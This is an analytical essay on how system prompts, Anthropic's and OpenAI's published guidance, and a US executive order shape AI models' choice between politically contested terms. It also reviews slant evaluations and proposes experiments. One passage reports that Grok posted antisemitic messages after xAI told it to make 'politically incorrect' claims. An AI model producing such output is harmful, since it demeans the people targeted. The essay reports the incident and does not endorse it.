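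### What a system prompt does differently

A system prompt does not change the model's weights, so it affects the model's words only while it is in the context. If an operator deletes the line "use neutral terms", the model goes back to its trained default wording in the next conversation.

This makes system prompts quick to change, but it also means they may not apply everywhere the model is used. In 2025, Anthropic added its list of even-handed behaviors, which includes a preference for neutral terminology, to the system prompt of its Claude.ai app. Anthropic calls this "not a foolproof method" but reports that the prompt can make a substantial difference to Claude's responses. Businesses that build on the model through Anthropic's programming interface don't have to follow the same standards. A reader could therefore see one default word in Claude's app and a different one on a newspaper's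 website that uses the same model.

Outsiders often can't see the system prompt. In one worked example from OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, a system message forbids the model to use "delve", and the user asks whether the instructions include that word. The approved answer is a refusal to help. Lying would break the rules, but so would an honest "yes". If an operator had banned "illegal immigrant" in a confidential prompt, a user who asked about it should get the same refusal. Only a comparison of answers with and without the prompt would reveal the ban.

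xAI has published Grok's system prompts since May 2025. For a few days that July, the prompt told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated, and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. xAI removed the line on politically incorrect claims after Grok posted antisemitic messages. Both instructions were about claims and viewpoints. Neither told Grok what to call anyone, though a model told to distrust the media might also move away from newspaper vocabulary. Nobody seems to have measured whether Grok did.

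### Anthropic's guidance

Anthropic's 2025 post lists six behaviors the company wants from Claude on political subjects. Five concern opinions, accuracy, balance and respect, and the other is to "adopt neutral terminology over politically-loaded terminology where possible". "Where possible" implies that sometimes no neutral term exists, but the post doesn't cover what Claude should do then. None of the seven character traits quoted in the post mentions terminology.

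*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in January 2026, also makes neutral rather than loaded terminology the default and lets operators change that. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, which helps explain why there is no list of approved words. They grant that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify, but they reserve rules for cases where errors have severe consequences, which presumably don't include a poor choice of noun.

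They also worry that narrow rules might generalize badly. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when that doesn't serve the person, might come to see itself as the kind of thing that cares more about covering itself than about the person in front of it. Similarly, a model trained to write "undocumented" might pick up other liberal vocabulary, or even liberal positions, and one trained to write "illegal" might shift the opposite way. That is an extrapolation from their argument, but it could be tested with little compute by fine-tuning a small model on one noun and then checking which others it uses.

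It is hard to tell when a model has broken guidance that relies on judgment. Anyone could count violations of an instruction to write "people without legal status", but a critic and a defender of the word "undocumented" can both cite "neutral terminology where possible" in their favor.

### OpenAI's Model Spec from 2024 to 2026

The first Model Spec was the most explicit about vocabulary. Under the heading "Assume an objective point of view", OpenAI wanted the assistant to use neutral language, "steering clear of biased or loaded terms" unless they were directly quoted or attributed to a specific source.

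By October 2025, OpenAI had changed that sentence to tell the model to avoid "subjective terms" on sensitive topics unless it was quoting or citing someone. The edit may have been mere tidying, but the new wording is weaker for contested pairs of terms. A subjective term, such as "disgraceful", expresses an opinion. "Illegal immigrant" and "undocumented immigrant" are both loaded, but people who use them usually think they are stating a fact, about the law in the first case and about papers in the second, and some would deny that their term is subjective.

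The 2025 version also gave the rule on objectivity a level of authority, which determines what can override it. OpenAI made the rule a "user-level" default, which only an explicit request overrides, whereas contextual cues are enough to override a "guideline". A user who merely writes "illegal aliens" in a question has given only a contextual cue, so on a strict reading the Spec did not let the model drop neutral language just because the user had. Anthropic's constitution leaves more room for mirroring the user's language. Askell and colleagues want Claude to respect unstated standards that a user probably has. Their example is a preferred programming language, but a preference for certain political terms could also count.

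A model may learn more about which nouns to use from OpenAI's worked examples than from its rules. In one approved answer about affirmative action, the model attributes each side's vocabulary to that side, saying that proponents want to "level the playing field" and that critics see "a form of discrimination". But it keeps the user's term, "affirmative action", and doesn't mention rival names such as "racial preferences".

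In another example, a user wants an argument that Stalin was a good leader. The approved answer refers to Stalin's "regime", a word that few people use for a government they support. An example can pass on a word like this even if its writer never thought of it as a choice. Few readers would object to "regime" in Stalin's case, but it is also half of a contested pair in the study by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, where "the Kiev regime" marked the pro-Russian version of a question.

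OpenAI revised the Spec twice in the second half of 2026. The August revision clarified how the model should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). This could affect how the model responds to terms that imply a claim. If a user asks about "the death tax", the model might correct the term by explaining that the tax falls on estates and that most deaths trigger none, or it might just answer the question.

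OpenAI made the larger revision on October 29, reorganizing the Spec around five values and removing most of the detailed guidance on style. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values well enough to use good judgment where their instructions run out. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that style should now adapt to people's preferences, while approaching questions objectively remains one of the stronger defaults. People can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) agrees on this point. Neither article mentions loaded or subjective terms.

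Under the new arrangement, it matters whether a noun counts as style or as perspective. The model should adopt the user's word if the choice between "undocumented" and "illegal" is a matter of style, but stay neutral until the user asks otherwise if the choice expresses a perspective. There are good arguments for both readings. People learn such words from those around them, much as they learn to say "soda" or "pop", and often intend no political message. But listeners draw political conclusions from the words anyway, and a model that repeats one user's "illegal aliens" and another's "undocumented neighbors" comes close to flattery.

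Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new complaint is that many of the added examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. One such case is a term pair in which each noun looks objective to half the country. The instruction "be objective" and an easy example about taxes won't help a model choose between them.

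### Federal rules on "unbiased" AI

In July 2025 the U.S. government also asked for neutrality in the language models that federal agencies buy, when President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Briefly's *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* points out that the government is the technology industry's biggest buyer, so the order puts pressure on companies well beyond their federal contracts. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to write the order's principles into those contracts.

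The order requires models to be truth-seeking and to serve as "neutral, nonpartisan tools." It bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. Vendors can partly comply by disclosing documents such as system prompts, specifications and evaluations.

The word "intentionally" separates a developer that instructs its model to write "undocumented" from one whose model uses the term because of its pretraining text, even if users see the same answers. An official could call the instruction ideological because it was a deliberate choice. The order may therefore give companies a reason to keep their written guidance vague. It also doesn't define a neutral term, and the government that wrote it is a party to the dispute, having just restored "illegal alien" in its own documents.

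### Which term is neutral?

One of Anthropic's character traits for Claude is to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". This suggests defining a neutral term as one that doesn't help a reader guess the writer's politics.

The 2005 congressional counts of "estate tax" and "death tax" make it possible to try this out. If a listener knows only that a speaker is equally likely to belong to either party, then each party's share of "estate tax" (0.848 for Democrats, 0.112 for Republicans) gives the probability that someone who uses that name is a Democrat:

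0.848 / (0.848 + 0.112) ≈ 0.88

The same calculation for "death tax" gives an 85% probability that the speaker is a Republican. So "estate tax" predicted a speaker's party slightly better than the slogan did. Most people would still call "estate tax" neutral, because it is the legal name and appears in accounting textbooks as well as speeches. They are using a different definition, in which neutral means official.

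Official usage doesn't provide a single neutral term for immigrants, because federal statutes use "alien" and agencies have reversed their preferred vocabulary twice since 2021. Majority usage favors "illegal immigrant", which more than half of the voters in the Napolitan poll picked. If a neutral term is one that neither side objects to, neither of the common names qualifies. An instruction to be neutral doesn't specify which of these definitions to use, so the model's choice depends only on its pretraining and ratings.

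The associations of the words in an instruction may affect which terms a model chooses. Watson and colleagues found that, for gendered words, asking models for "correct" or "natural" language gave results close to those for conservative values. "Neutral" might also have associations. Much of the text that discusses which words are neutral comes from style guides, universities and advocacy groups, many of which recommend against "illegal". A model that has learned from such text could take "use neutral terms" as a request for the words those sources recommend. This is a guess about the mechanism, but it would explain how a sincere request for neutrality could increase a lean.

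A developer could use several methods to avoid favoring one contested term over another. These methods work differently for "undocumented immigrant" and "illegal immigrant" than for "pro-life" and "anti-abortion", two names for the movement against legal abortion.

Using both terms, as in "undocumented immigrants, whom others call illegal immigrants", is the most transparent option because it shows the reader that a dispute exists. This suits a question about the immigration debate but is a distraction in an answer about what tuition different states charge. It also only postpones the choice, since an answer of several paragraphs has to repeat the noun, and by the third mention the model will be using just one term. The order matters too, because readers take the first term as the real name and the second as the alternative. Abortion raises the same problems, though a reader who asks about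 the movement is more likely to want to know what each side calls it.

In 2013, AP chose to describe immigrants instead of labeling them, which is probably the best general answer for that pair of terms. "People living in the country without legal permission" attaches no label to anyone. But a description commits the writer to factual claims that a label can leave vague. Some people brought to the United States as children have temporary protection from deportation but no lawful immigration status. Whether they are in the country "without legal permission" is arguable, and it matters for tuition because some states treat them differently from other students. "People who oppose legal abortion" is accurate, and few of the people it describes would mind it. "Opponents of abortion rights" looks just as descriptive but presupposes that a right to abortion exists.

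Using each side's name for itself works well for movements. "Pro-life" and "pro-choice" are both flattering, so a model that uses both treats the sides alike. Anthropic's guidance supports this when Claude presents a side's case, since Claude is meant to describe views in ways that side would "recognize and support". A skeptic can reply that two flattering names don't make an account neutral, and that an answer full of them promotes each side in turn.

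The approach does not work for immigrants, because the people named are not one of the sides in the argument. If "self-description" means the immigrants' own preferred term, many would presumably choose something other than "illegal", so the rule would favor one side's term. If it means each side's name for the immigrants, the model would write "illegal immigrants" in the paragraph for restriction and "undocumented immigrants" in the paragraph against. That is reasonable in an answer about the debate, but it doesn't settle which term to use when someone only asks who pays in-state tuition.

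So no single rule covers both pairs. A developer could write a short entry for each contested pair, as a newsroom does, and accept the complaints. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* suggests why a developer might hesitate. The company argues that it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society. Choosing nouns is a smaller matter, but publishing a list would make the company publicly responsible for every entry. The company adds that the Spec's preamble should help when it is unclear how to apply the rules, but the preamble is about benefiting humanity, which doesn't favor either noun.

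### Does an instruction to be neutral work?

The largest test with human judges suggests that prompting a model to be neutral at least changes how its answers come across. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) collected 180,126 judgments from 10,007 Americans on answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Raters, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. When the researchers prompted models to take a neutral stance, the answers expressed more ambivalence and raters found them less slanted. Republicans also became somewhat more interested in using the models.

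This is good evidence that a sentence in a prompt can change perceived slant, but much weaker evidence about nouns, because raters judged whole answers. Their ratings combine the position, the choice of arguments, the tone and the vocabulary. Raters might call an answer more neutral because it gained a paragraph of opposing arguments, even if it kept every use of "undocumented". Showing raters copies of an answer that differ only in the noun would isolate the noun's effect on perceived slant.

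The developers' own tests don't fill the gap. Anthropic's test with paired prompts grades the answers on three things: whether both requests get equally good help, whether the answers acknowledge opposing views, and whether the model refuses. Terminology isn't among them, although it is on Anthropic's list of desired behaviors. The scores for equal help in November 2025 were:

| Model | Even-handedness | System prompt in the test |
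|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

Some models had a system prompt and others didn't, so the ranking mixes the effects of training with those of the prompt. Anthropic cautions that differences in configuration may have affected the results.

Adding a noun count to this test wouldn't quite measure the default either, because the partisan requests already signal a preference. The grader was also a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of even-handedness judgments, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another 85% of the time. Agreement between models is better evidence against random error than against a bias in their shared vocabulary, since two models that both treat "undocumented" as the ordinary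 word would both fail to flag it. Anthropic acknowledges that a cruder test, comparing only the length of the answers, would miss "subtle bias in word choice".

OpenAI published its own evaluation in October 2025. According to Briefly, it wrote about 500 questions by phrasing each topic in five ways, from emotionally charged conservative wording to the liberal equivalent. OpenAI graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. A one-sided noun could affect some of these grades, but OpenAI did not score it separately. Only the neutrally phrased questions, roughly a fifth of the set, could reveal the model's default noun.

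Other researchers have begun to audit whether models follow their developers' documents. *SpecEval* (2025) finds significant gaps between what developers promise and what their models do. OpenAI acknowledges that its own models do not yet fully reflect its Model Spec, and repeated this in October 2026. An instruction such as "avoid subjective terms" can't be audited until someone decides which terms are subjective. No published audit seems to have tested compliance on contested term pairs.

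A more useful experiment would test how models interpret an instruction to use "neutral terms". A researcher could ask the same few hundred neutral questions under several system prompts. One would contain that instruction, and the others would each specify a definition instead, such as the terms most Americans use, the terms in federal law, or terms that neither side objects to. If the answers under "neutral terms" closely matched those under one of the definitions, that would be fair evidence that the model interprets "neutral" that way. Repeating the test on a base model, with the instruction placed before a half-written answer, would help show whether the interpretation existed before tuning.
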